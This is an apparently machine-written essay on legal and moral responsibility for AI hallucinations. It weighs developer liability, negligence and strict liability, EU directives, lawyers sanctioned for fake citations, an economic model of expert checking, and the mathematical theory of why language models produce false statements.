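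Fabrication is so well known that developers aren't the only ones who should expect it. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) calls it a foreseeable engineering risk, but uses the point mainly against lawyers who file briefs citing invented cases. To hold developers in particular responsible, critics also have to show that developers are better placed than others to address the problem.

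### Rane's foreseeability paradox

Rane (2026) argues for this view in *The Foreseeability Paradox*. The paradox is that ordinary people can't anticipate how a model will behave, while the developers who could find out have little reason to investigate.

People predict one another by imagining what others think and want, which psychologists call theory of mind. They also tend to treat fluent speech as a sign of good sense, which works fairly well with humans. Post-training makes fluency a poor guide to chatbots, because human raters mark down the falsehoods they notice but can give high scores to those that sound right. The falsehoods that remain after training are therefore often ones that have already fooled a careful reader.

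Models also go wrong in ways that a person wouldn't. When Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office shop, Claude stocked it with cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal. Rane thinks it unreasonable to expect consumers to foresee behaviour like this.

Developers can't foresee a model's false or harmful outputs by intuition, but they can test for them. The developer of a closed model, one whose weights are not public, has the access, computing power and staff to do so thoroughly. But testing costs money and can delay a release, and a record of bad results could help someone suing the company. Leading AI labs are also under heavy pressure to outpace their rivals and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause (Kolt, 2024).

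The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all publish safety tests of their major models, so Rane goes too far in writing that they don't publish any tests of how their systems could go wrong. The tungsten cube example comes from a report that Anthropic put on its own website. Still, developers largely decide what to test and how much to reveal.

Rane's remedy is a set of presumptions, meaning things that courts and regulators would take as true until someone produced enough evidence against them. The law already does something similar when one side holds most of the information. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court can infer carelessness from an accident if the defendant controlled whatever caused it. The main presumptions would be:

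- People will credit AI systems with human-like understanding, so developers must allow for this in their safety tests.
- AI behaviour differs from human behaviour and is harder to predict.
- Nobody should use AI where its decisions carry a significant possibility of harm to people.

A developer could rebut them in four ways. It could publish detailed studies of the model's behaviour, including how it is likely to fail. It could have independent testers try the model on a representative sample of real uses. It could give outsiders the data and code they need to check the results, in confidence if necessary. And it could submit the model to a new review before anyone used it for a different purpose. Rane warns of a tool built to help with bail decisions, which its maker later sold for use in sentencing.

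If a case reached court, the judge would ask whether the developer had tested for known faults such as racial bias, and whether the tests resembled real use. The judge would also ask who supplied the test data, whether outsiders could see it, and whether anyone had removed embarrassing results. The court would also consider how serious the harm from unpredictable behaviour could be in that use, and whether a human could override the system.

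Rane applies this to an imaginary hiring tool that has learned never to choose student athletes, redheads or people from a certain postcode. Nobody would guess that combination. US discrimination law doesn't protect any of these groups, so the developer currently has no legal reason to look for such a bias. But the developer could know that hiring tools pick up arbitrary patterns from their training data, and it could find some of them by testing the tool on a wide variety of applicants. Under the presumptions, it would have a reason to do so.

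Rane suggests that a company might reduce its responsibility for later accidents by publishing its test results, because this makes the danger more foreseeable to others. That seems fair to a business customer who reads the results and buys the product anyway, but it's much less fair to a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, or to a woman whose employer gets false information about her from a chatbot. Neither chose to use the system, and they may never have seen the results. For their sake, a developer should get credit for fixing the problems its tests reveal, not just for publishing the results.

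### How much care is enough

Once a court knows what a developer could have foreseen, it has to decide what the developer should have done about it. In negligence cases, a well-known guide is the formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A person should take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss. If a $30 repair would remove a 1 per cent chance of a $10,000 accident, the expected loss is $100 and care requires the repair. If the repair costs $150, it doesn't. Juries weigh likelihood, severity and possible precautions without necessarily doing the sum, and, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes, scholars disagree about whether the formula defines negligence.

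For a product that millions of people use, the expected number of harms can replace *P*. Suppose a small chatbot gives 10 million answers a year, and 20 of them falsely accuse someone of wrongdoing, costing each victim $50,000. A filter costing $300,000 a year would stop 16 of the accusations. For another $500,000, human reviewers could check what the filter lets through and would stop three of the remaining four.

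| Precautions | Yearly cost of precautions | Accusations left | Loss to victims | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 20 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Filter | $300,000 | 4 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Filter and reviewers | $800,000 | 1 | $50,000 | $850,000 |

The filter prevents $800,000 of losses for $300,000, so the developer would be negligent without it. The reviewers would cost $500,000 and prevent only $150,000 of losses, so reasonable care doesn't require them. (The cost of a precaution should also include what users lose if, for example, a filter blocks true answers too.)

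A developer that installs the filter owes nothing under negligence to the four people its chatbot still accuses, while under strict liability it pays them $200,000. Yet it has the same incentive under both rules to install the filter and not hire the reviewers. A strictly liable developer pays the total in the last column, which is lowest with the filter alone.

This equivalence depends on the court knowing the costs and benefits of a filter. In a negligence case, a victim has to show that a filter was available, what it would have cost and how much it would have helped. If only the developer has that information, it may escape liability despite having no filter. Under strict liability, the developer weighs the costs and benefits itself, and it saves money if it invents a better filter, even one that no court has heard of.

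### Why the developer might pay without being at fault

A common argument for strict liability rests on this difficulty of proof. Because AI is opaque, the argument goes, victims will usually be unable to prove negligence or a defect. Making companies pay for all the injuries their AI causes would give them a reason to adopt safe practices, and their liability insurance would compensate the victims. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, describes this as the mainstream view, though he thinks the theory behind it is biased in favour of strict liability.

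Supporters usually add that, in fairness, whoever profits from a risky activity should also bear its losses. Another argument is based on efficiency. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law as implying that liability should fall on the party that can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. Lawyers and economists often call this party the cheapest cost avoider.

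The developer is often the party best placed to prevent invented facts. One improvement in post-training can help every company and person who uses the model, whereas millions of users would each have to check their own answers. But an airline knows its refund policy better than the developer of its chatbot does, so it can more easily catch a false statement about refunds. Shavell's analysis also implies that if several parties can reduce a risk, any party that faces no liability will do too little. The efficiency argument therefore supports making developers liable, but not solely liable.

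*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes another limit on strict liability. It argues that the rule fits best where an AI system works as a simple tool and a defect in it causes the harm. If a person and an AI agent have planned and acted together over a long period, the paper recommends that courts examine how they divided the work.

Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, want a much broader rule for the European Union. They were responding to the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. The directive would still have required fault but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault led to the harmful output. Noto La Diega and Bezerra counted six conditions that a case might have to meet before that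 presumption applied, and thought few victims would benefit.

Their main objection was to basing liability on fault. A duty of care requires people to prevent harms they can foresee, so nobody breaches it when a generative model causes an unforeseeable harm, however bad the harm is. They conclude that only strict liability can cover such cases. They also want a single set of rules across the EU, since the proposed directive would have let each country keep its own more generous rules. They suggest Italy's law on dangerous activities as a possible model. It makes whoever carries on the activity pay for any damage unless they can prove that they took suitable measures to prevent it.

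Abungu thinks courts can treat these harms as foreseeable and so keep the law of negligence, while Noto La Diega and Bezerra think many of them are unforeseeable and that negligence therefore fails. Both approaches make developers liable. However, Noto La Diega and Bezerra would let companies plead extraordinary events beyond their control, and they are open to a defence for risks that science could not have revealed at the time. If courts interpreted those defences generously, companies could again avoid liability by arguing that nobody could have known about the risk.

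The Commission withdrew its proposal in February 2025. Nannini argues in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* that this made innovation harder by leaving companies to deal with 27 different national systems. Bertolini's 2025 study for the European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, again recommended strict liability, but only for high-risk systems and with a single operator responsible for each. Noto La Diega and Bezerra had already rejected limiting strict liability to high-risk systems, arguing that degrees of risk are useful for deciding on precautions but matter less once someone has been hurt. Separate EU rules extend strict product liability to software and AI, but a victim must still show that the product was defective. Member states have to adopt these rules by 9 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Great Reversal in European AI Governance*.

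### Objections to holding developers responsible

Liability might drive useful products off the market. Suppose the small chatbot described above earns $400,000 a year. After paying for the filter, its developer makes a profit of $100,000 under negligence but a loss of $100,000 under strict liability. Supporters reply that the $200,000 of harm was always part of the cost of the service, and that the developer can cover it by charging two cents more per answer. If users won't pay that, perhaps the service isn't worth its cost. This reply is less convincing for free chatbots, whose users may get far more value than the developer earns.

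Noto La Diega and Bezerra add that strict liability for defective products has existed in the EU for decades and led to few disputes, and that lawmakers could cap payments or subsidise insurance for small firms. Disputes may be rare partly because defects are hard to prove, so a broader rule could lead to more. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), which studies how mock jurors assign fault, proposes letting victims recover their whole loss from any negligent company or user involved. It concedes that this may slow small developers, but argues that stronger incentives to prevent and insure against harm are worth the delay.

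FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, objects that a chatbot's output is speech. US courts have long refused to hold speakers liable for the psychological effects of their words on a willing audience, even when the harm seemed foreseeable, so foreseeability alone may not be enough to make a developer liable there. But this protects developers much less when a chatbot falsely accuses someone, because that person wasn't a willing listener and defamation law has long covered false statements that damage a person's reputation.

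Ramakrishnan (2026) questions more radically whether lawsuits are the right tool at all. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he considers liability inadequate for the most advanced AI and in some respects "actively perverse". He wants government bodies or neutral experts to investigate and reduce the risks in advance. Noto La Diega and Bezerra would answer that safety rules have never prevented every accident, so people will still need a way to get compensation. Advance oversight and liability can work together.

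Developers of open models give up control of them by publishing the weights for anyone to download and change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a developer can't recall downloaded copies or ensure that users install corrections. Licence terms don't help much either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites reports of military use of Meta's open models, which Meta's licence prohibited. It concludes that developers have to build accountability into the release itself, for example by releasing powerful models in stages. A developer knows before publication that it will lose control, so it can fairly be held responsible for faults already in the model. It has a much better case for escaping liability if somebody else's retraining caused the fault.

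Some errors will also occur despite the best available care, like the four accusations that get past the filter. If the developer doesn't pay for these errors, the loss usually stays with the victim, who could do even less to prevent them and made no money from the chatbot. This is a reason to charge the developer, though doing so may seem harsh when it couldn't reasonably have prevented the error. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) favors a third option, in which people's own insurance covers unexpected losses, as it often does for car accidents and medical bills. That would compensate people who have insurance, but it would give the developer less reason to prevent errors unless the insurers could recover their money from it.

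Finally, making a company pay doesn't prove that it did anything wrong, and supporters of strict liability can accept this. Whether the company also deserves blame depends on its conduct, such as whether it ignored a known fault, chose tests it expected to pass, or hid bad results. A company that installed the filter, tested honestly and paid the four victims might deserve no blame. The victims might then not receive the apology that Löhr thinks a false statement calls for.

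## The view that those who deploy and use the models are responsible

On a third view, responsibility belongs mainly to the person who relied on the output, or to the business that chose to use a chatbot for the job. A false accusation that gets past a developer's filter often does no damage until somebody acts on it, for example by turning down a job applicant or printing the accusation in a newspaper.

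### Prompts, warnings and checks

The user knows what an answer is for. When someone asks for the usual dose of a drug, a wrong number is dangerous if they are treating a patient but harmless if they are writing a novel, and the developer can't tell which they are doing. Only the user can match the amount of checking to what is at stake. Users have often been warned, too. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) point out in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that some developers publish disclaimers that admit their models' imperfections and urge people to verify the answers.

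The user also writes the prompt. In an English assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked it to write her victim personal statement (VPS), which tells a court how a crime has affected someone. The officer instructed it "to achieve the highest sentence and the most tear-jerking VPS", according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). The Court of Appeal said no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement that way. Nobody could have predicted Copilot's exact words, but it produced the kind of statement the officer had asked for.

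Most prompts give much less reason to blame the user. Someone who asks who a local councillor is, and gets an invented conviction for fraud, did not ask for a falsehood. In a lawsuit by the activist Robby Starbuck, Google has blamed misuse of its tools, but that is a claim about unusual prompts. For neutral questions, the case against the user has to depend on what they did with the answer.

Deployers have some control over what their systems do. An airline, for instance, can restrict its chatbot to a few subjects and pass unusual requests to staff. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares. Deployers also decide whether anyone checks for mistakes. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to validate AI-generated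 content. The main reason was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. If that is typical, much of what looks like carelessness by users is the fault of their managers.

The argument is strongest for professionals. Clients pay them for their judgement, they are trained to recognise mistakes, and they had a duty to get things right long before chatbots existed. The pharmacist who prints an unchecked leaflet is one example, but by far the best-documented cases involve lawyers.

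### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It generally leaves out mere allegations and includes cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. Most of the cases involve fake citations. The database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

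In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers suing an airline filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, they produced supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

In February 2026, a US federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote that the court had considered a special rule on AI in 2024 but dropped it because lawyers already had a duty to submit accurate information. That duty applies to whatever a lawyer files, however the lawyer produced it. Elrod added that if ignorance of the risks had ever been an excuse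 for not verifying AI output, that "is certainly no longer so". The lawyer had also given evasive answers about how the errors arose, and the court would probably have been more lenient if she had been frank.

That September, New Mexico's highest court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 for contempt. He had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of his client's murder trial, expecting "a bulletproof summary", and then filed a brief containing testimony from witnesses who did not exist. He said he hadn't understood how far AI could hallucinate, and one of the justices asked him whether he watched the news, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

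The courts ask whether a competent lawyer would have known that such fakes occur and would have checked for them, not whether anyone could have predicted a particular fake. This applies to a user the same argument that Rane and Abungu use against developers. AEI, an American think tank, quotes another appeals court as saying that the duties of competence and candour apply "no matter the tools attorneys use".

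Judges differ on how severe to be. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that a third appeals court merely reminded a lawyer to take care, over the dissent of a judge who wanted sanctions for "an astonishing number" of wrong citations. Judges also divide responsibility among colleagues. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules but penalised only two, sparing the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the lawyer at fault led his own firm's subcommittee on AI. The court made him pay $2,500 himself but did not penalise the firm, which had written rules on AI and had trained over 200 staff. A deployer that has taken sensible precautions can apparently avoid blame when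 the individual responsible ignored them.

Most of the cases in the database, however, involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), says this is unsurprising in a country where most people can't afford a lawyer, and calls it a scandal that free or cheap AI tools have betrayed so many of them. These users chose the prompt and signed the filing, just as a lawyer does, but they know much less about what a real citation looks like and often have no better source of help.

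### Who should pay when an expert can check

De Chiara and colleagues use an economic model to examine whether overall results would be better if the AI's developer had to pay for harm to third parties or if the expert who relied on the AI had to pay.

Their expert chooses between a safe course worth nothing extra, such as settling a lawsuit, and a risky one worth *V*, such as going to trial. With probability *q* the circumstances are bad, and the risky course then does harm *H* to somebody else and the expert loses *d* in reputation. The AI advises on whether to take the risky course. With probability *ρ*, its reliability, the advice is correct. Otherwise it's a hallucination, which is right half the time, so the advice is right with probability (1 + *ρ*)/2 overall. The expert can spend *k* on a check that detects a hallucination with probability *m*.

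The economists set *V* = 4, *H* = 20, *d* = 4, *q* = 0.3, *k* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.8 for one of their graphs. Without advice, an expert who must pay for harm expects 4 − 0.3 × (20 + 4) = −3.2 from the risky course, so avoids it.

Now suppose the AI is reliable half the time, and consider 1,000 cases. Circumstances are bad in 300 of them. The AI hallucinates in 150 of those, and in 75 of these the coin toss comes out as "go ahead". An expert who is liable checks each go-ahead and catches 80 per cent of these hallucinations, so 15 people get hurt. An expert who isn't liable risks only some reputation, too little to make checking worthwhile, so all 75 people get hurt.

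The developer's behaviour changes as well. In the model, the expert can't see how much the developer has spent on accuracy, so a developer that isn't liable can't charge more for a better product and doesn't improve it. A liable developer does. With the cost of improvement that the economists assume for the same graph, the results are:

| Starting reliability | Who pays for harm | Reliability after investment | Does the expert check? | People hurt per 1,000 cases |
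|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Expert | 50% | Yes | 15 |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 55 |
| 90% | Expert | 90% | No | 15 |
| 90% | Developer | 98% | No | 3 |

At 90 per cent reliability, even a liable expert stops checking, because the checks cost more than they save. With these numbers, the switch comes at about 89 per cent. Making the expert liable then has no advantage over making the developer liable, and it removes the developer's reason to improve reliability. Counting all the costs and benefits, expert liability is better in this example when starting reliability is between roughly 14 and 65 per cent, and developer liability is better above that.

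De Chiara and colleagues prove a general result for this kind of risky work. Holding the expert who uses the technology liable can be the better rule only if it leads the expert to check the output, and once the technology is good enough, holding the developer liable is always better. If they are right, the case for holding users liable should weaken as models improve.

Other results are less expected. Experts who care a lot about their reputation may check even when the developer pays, sometimes more than is worthwhile, or may avoid the AI. If experts become better at catching hallucinations, the developer may spend less on preventing them. Under a compromise in which the developer pays only if the expert has checked, experts check too much, sometimes only to make the developer pay, and courts must establish who checked what.

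The conclusion would also change if everyone could see how accurate the AI was. Buyers would then pay more for accuracy, and making the expert liable would give both sides the right incentives. Anyone who wants to hold users responsible therefore has a strong reason to want developers to publish their test results.

This is a theoretical model with a single developer and no data on real experts. It assumes that whoever is liable can afford to pay, which is doubtful for people representing themselves in court. Its most important assumption is that experts judge the risks correctly. They can't see the developer's investment, but they correctly infer how reliable the AI is and know how good their own checks are. An expert who wrongly believes the AI is 95 per cent reliable won't check its output, even if they are liable for errors.

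### Whether people catch the errors

Citations to nonexistent cases are easy to catch, and the Free Law Project, a non-profit where Hicks works, offers free tools for comparing AI's work with court records. But Elrod writes that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. Someone has to read the decision to catch those. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the lawyer responded to a complaint about fabricated quotations by removing the quotation marks and leaving the false descriptions of the cases in place.

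A check also has to be independent of the model. The lawyers in *Mata* asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions and received more fabricated material. Specialist products that look up legal sources are not fully reliable either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in such tools, although those figures are now old.

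Checking also takes time. If one answer in 200 contains a serious error and each check takes five minutes, a user spends an average of nearly 17 hours on checks for every error found. That is reasonable for a murder appeal, but hardly anyone will do it for everyday questions. Axios points out that double-checking can use up the time AI was supposed to save.

Experts don't always catch a model's errors. In July 2025 a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an entire opinion that contained fabricated quotations. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) cites the incident in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* to argue for strong restraint in legal work. She thinks fluent, human-like text encourages professionals to defer to it, so human oversight can become a formality. Fortune (2026) reports that experts are no less likely than others to be fooled, citing fabricated references in biomedical papers and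 Charlotin's list. The evidence doesn't support that comparison, because a list of failures leaves out the cases in which experts spotted the fake and deleted it. Such a list can't show what share of errors experts miss, or whether other people miss more.

Evidence on warnings has the same weakness. Lawyers have had years of headlines and training courses about fake citations, yet according to Fortune, cases involving them rose from two or three a month in early 2025 to about five a day a year later. More lawyers were using AI by then, so warnings may have helped without stopping the rise. But warnings do fail with some people. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who, on learning that he had cited an invented precedent, promised it wouldn't happen again and cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

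A recent decline in cases complicates the view that users should bear the main burden. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He told Robert that he attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. If he is right, developers have done more to reduce fake citations than vigilant users have. The count may also have fallen because courts are missing the subtler errors that Elrod describes.

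The difficulty of catching errors excuses professionals and deployers less than it excuses ordinary users. A lawyer who can't verify a brief can decline to file it, and a hospital that can't review a chatbot's advice can decline to offer it. For them, the difficulty is partly a reason not to use the tool for that job. Ordinary users can also decline to use it, but they are less likely to know that they need to.

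### People who never used the chatbot

Warnings and checks don't help someone who isn't in the conversation. Krietzberg reported in *A crisis of hallucination* that ChatGPT once told a father he had killed two of his sons. The father knew this was false, but a neighbour or employer who got the same answer would not, and he might never find out. He would have accepted no disclaimer and had no answer to check. A warning may shift a risk from the developer to a user who goes ahead anyway, but users can't accept that risk on a stranger's behalf.

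Defenders of the developer reply that a falsehood on one person's screen harms nobody else, and that whoever repeats it does the harm. The court cases fit this argument well. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a New York judge's warning that fake opinions waste the opposing side's money and may damage the reputations of the real judges named in them. The New Mexico defendant, who is serving a life sentence, had his appeal argued with made-up testimony. None of these people chose to use ChatGPT, but in every case a lawyer with a duty to verify the text chose to file it.

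The reply is much weaker where nobody has such a duty. A landlord who reads a model's false claim that an applicant was convicted of arson can quietly choose someone else. He has repeated nothing, and the applicant will never learn why she lost the flat. Whether the reader believes the claim matters here, and the journalist in *Walters v. OpenAI* did not believe the one he read. Where a company's website shows AI-written text directly to the public, the company is passing the claim on, so the reply makes the deployer responsible rather than the reader.

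Blaming the person who repeats a falsehood does not excuse its source. If a man makes up a story about his neighbour and a newspaper prints it unchecked, both have wronged her. A developer doesn't make up a story deliberately, so its fault, if any, is of a different kind, but a user's carelessness doesn't remove it. That carelessness is a good reason to hold the user responsible as well as the developer, but not instead of the developer.

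### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Court records contain only the errors that users missed and somebody else then caught. A better test would give people real tasks and a chatbot whose errors the researchers already knew. The errors would occur about as often as they do in ordinary use, because participants would become unusually suspicious if errors were much more common. The researchers would record how often people checked answers, how many errors they caught, and how many true answers they rejected. They would test both professionals and the public, and randomly assign participants to see no warning, a general disclaimer, or a note of doubt on the answers most likely to be wrong.

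Suppose a chatbot made 100 harmful false claims. If users caught 95 of them, it would be fair to expect users to check. If they caught only 20 when given a general disclaimer but 80 when the doubtful answers carried a note, the disclaimer would be a poor defence for a developer that could have supplied the note. If professionals caught nearly all the errors when they checked but seldom checked, they would deserve the blame that courts now give them, and so would employers who left them no time. If they checked carefully and still missed most of the errors, they couldn't fulfil a duty to verify, and the remedy would have to be better models or keeping AI out of that work.

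To study harm to third parties, the researchers should include questions about named strangers and measure how many participants believe a false accusation and would act on it, for instance by refusing to hire the person. A low number would support the claim that the harm comes mainly from people who repeat the accusation. A high number would mean that a chatbot's answer can harm someone even when the reader tells nobody.

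## Whether training must produce false statements

How much blame a developer deserves for a false answer depends partly on whether better training would have prevented it. Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical answer in a preprint of September 2025 and a revised version that *Nature* published in April 2026. They conclude that pretraining pushes a model towards some falsehoods even when every statement in the training text is true, and that many of these falsehoods survive post-training because of how the industry scores its models. Three of the four researchers have worked at OpenAI.

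### Generating and classifying

A base model could avoid errors by reciting its training text or by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then fail at the task of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of the text it learned from. Kalai and colleagues set out to show that a model that does this well will still make errors.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares writing true statements with a task that looks easier, classifying a given statement as valid or false. Any language model can serve as a classifier, because a tester can count a statement as valid when the model gives it a high probability. If facts of some kind are impossible to classify, a model that matches its training text will also get them wrong when it writes about them.

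To make this exact, the researchers take a set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*. They write |*V*| and |*E*| for the number of each. "I don't know" counts as valid, and so does all the training text. In their "Is-It-Valid" test, half the items come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random. The classifier labels an item valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and an error otherwise. They then prove that

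err ≥ 2·errᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of test items that the classifier mislabels.
- |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the 1/|*E*| threshold and the share of the training source that those texts make up.

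The proof has a separate case for each of the two ways of mislabelling an item. If the classifier accepts an error, the model must give that text a probability above 1/|*E*|. The test presents the same text with a probability of only 1/(2|*E*|), because errors make up half the test and each is equally likely. The model therefore generates the accepted errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

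If the classifier rejects valid texts that make up a share *r* of the training source, they add *r*/2 to the mislabelling rate. The model gives all the texts below the threshold, valid and false together, a total probability of at least *r* − δ. Each of them has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the valid ones have a total probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|. The rest falls on errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

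A single birthday is enough to check the bound. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training data, then, ignoring abstention and leap years, one date is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is wrong about the valid date and right about the 364 errors, which makes errᵢᵢᵥ 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 0.99725, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 0.99726.

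The bound is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little probability in total, the training program could reduce the model's penalty by scaling all those probabilities down or up by the same factor. Once no such scaling reduces the penalty, δ is zero. The preprint reproduces OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but much less so after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards.

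### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next person's. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, each a question paired with either its answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by *N*. min|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and the 2 above it stands for the two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with √*N* allows for chance in what the training data include. The bound holds with at least 99 per cent probability, whatever the training method.

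The singleton rate estimates how much the model hasn't seen, an idea that comes from Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species on the list, the next bird has roughly a 20 per cent chance of being a species that isn't on the list. In the same way, a 20 per cent singleton rate suggests that about a fifth of future questions will be about birthdays the model never saw.

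The second step, which Kalai and colleagues call the "key trick", shows that no training method can help with those questions. The training program never sees the missing birthdays, so the mathematics is the same as if someone drew them at random after training, and no classifier can do better than chance on them.

Suppose sr is 0.20 and each question has 364 wrong answers, so that 2/364 takes off about 0.005. The result then depends heavily on *N*:

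| Training examples (*N*) | Allowance for chance | Lower bound on err, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | none (below zero) |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

With 10,000 examples, the bound is negative, so it rules nothing out. It becomes positive at about 330,000 examples and reaches about 0.18 minus δ at 100 million.

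A base model could come very close to this minimum. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated model that memorises every answer in its data. On a question that isn't in the data, it abstains as often as the training source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most about 0.20. This model gets every birthday that appeared once in its data right, so the theory doesn't imply that models must forget one-off facts. The theory uses these singletons only to estimate how many facts are missing from the data.

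Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that result becomes uninformative once the training text is large compared with the number of plausible statements missing from it, though a further assumption removes the problem. The newer bound relies on the idealised assumptions that each fact can be written in only one way and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues accept that the second assumption is unrealistic but expect more errors without it. They also cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirmed the link between hallucinations, singletons and calibration.

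For facts with a fixed form, such as birthdays, a developer could estimate the singleton rate (the share of facts that appear only once in the training data) before training, and so foresee roughly how often the base model would invent a date.

### Errors on facts that aren't rare

Most country capitals appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound doesn't imply that models must get any of them wrong. Models seldom do get capitals wrong, but a low bound doesn't guarantee accuracy, and models make many mistakes that can't be explained by how rarely a fact appears in the training text.

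Some false statements come from what Kalai and colleagues call a poor model, meaning one that can't represent a pattern, or could represent it but fits it badly. Counting letters is one example. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, counts letters reliably by spelling the word out. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two had similar training data, and so conclude that V3 was a poor model for the task.

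They prove a bound for this case too, using an older kind of language model that predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't determine whether "was completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because "she" or "he" is too far back. If both versions are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

Published references fit the theory less well. Authors publicise their work, so a typical book or article turns up on web pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists. Few references should therefore be singletons, which appear only once in the training data, yet invented references have been among the most prominent hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues reply, correctly, that this doesn't contradict a lower bound, and suggest that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles. The singleton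 rate therefore explains little about these hallucinations, and calling the model poor does little to explain the remaining errors. If the model is at fault, the errors do look more avoidable, since a developer can connect it to a database, although legal research tools that consult one have still produced false citations.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether such errors come from missing knowledge. They took pairs of similar scientists from Wikipedia and had a model write a description that fitted both, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. In the main test, they gave a model the two names and the description, without web access, and asked it to choose the scientist who matched. They also asked it separately about the deciding fact for each scientist.

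Over 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Across the eight model settings, between 36 and 80 per cent of errors occurred even though the model answered both of the separate questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, answered both correctly for 76 per cent of the items but chose the wrong scientist in 19 per cent of those. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight settings made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4 per cent.

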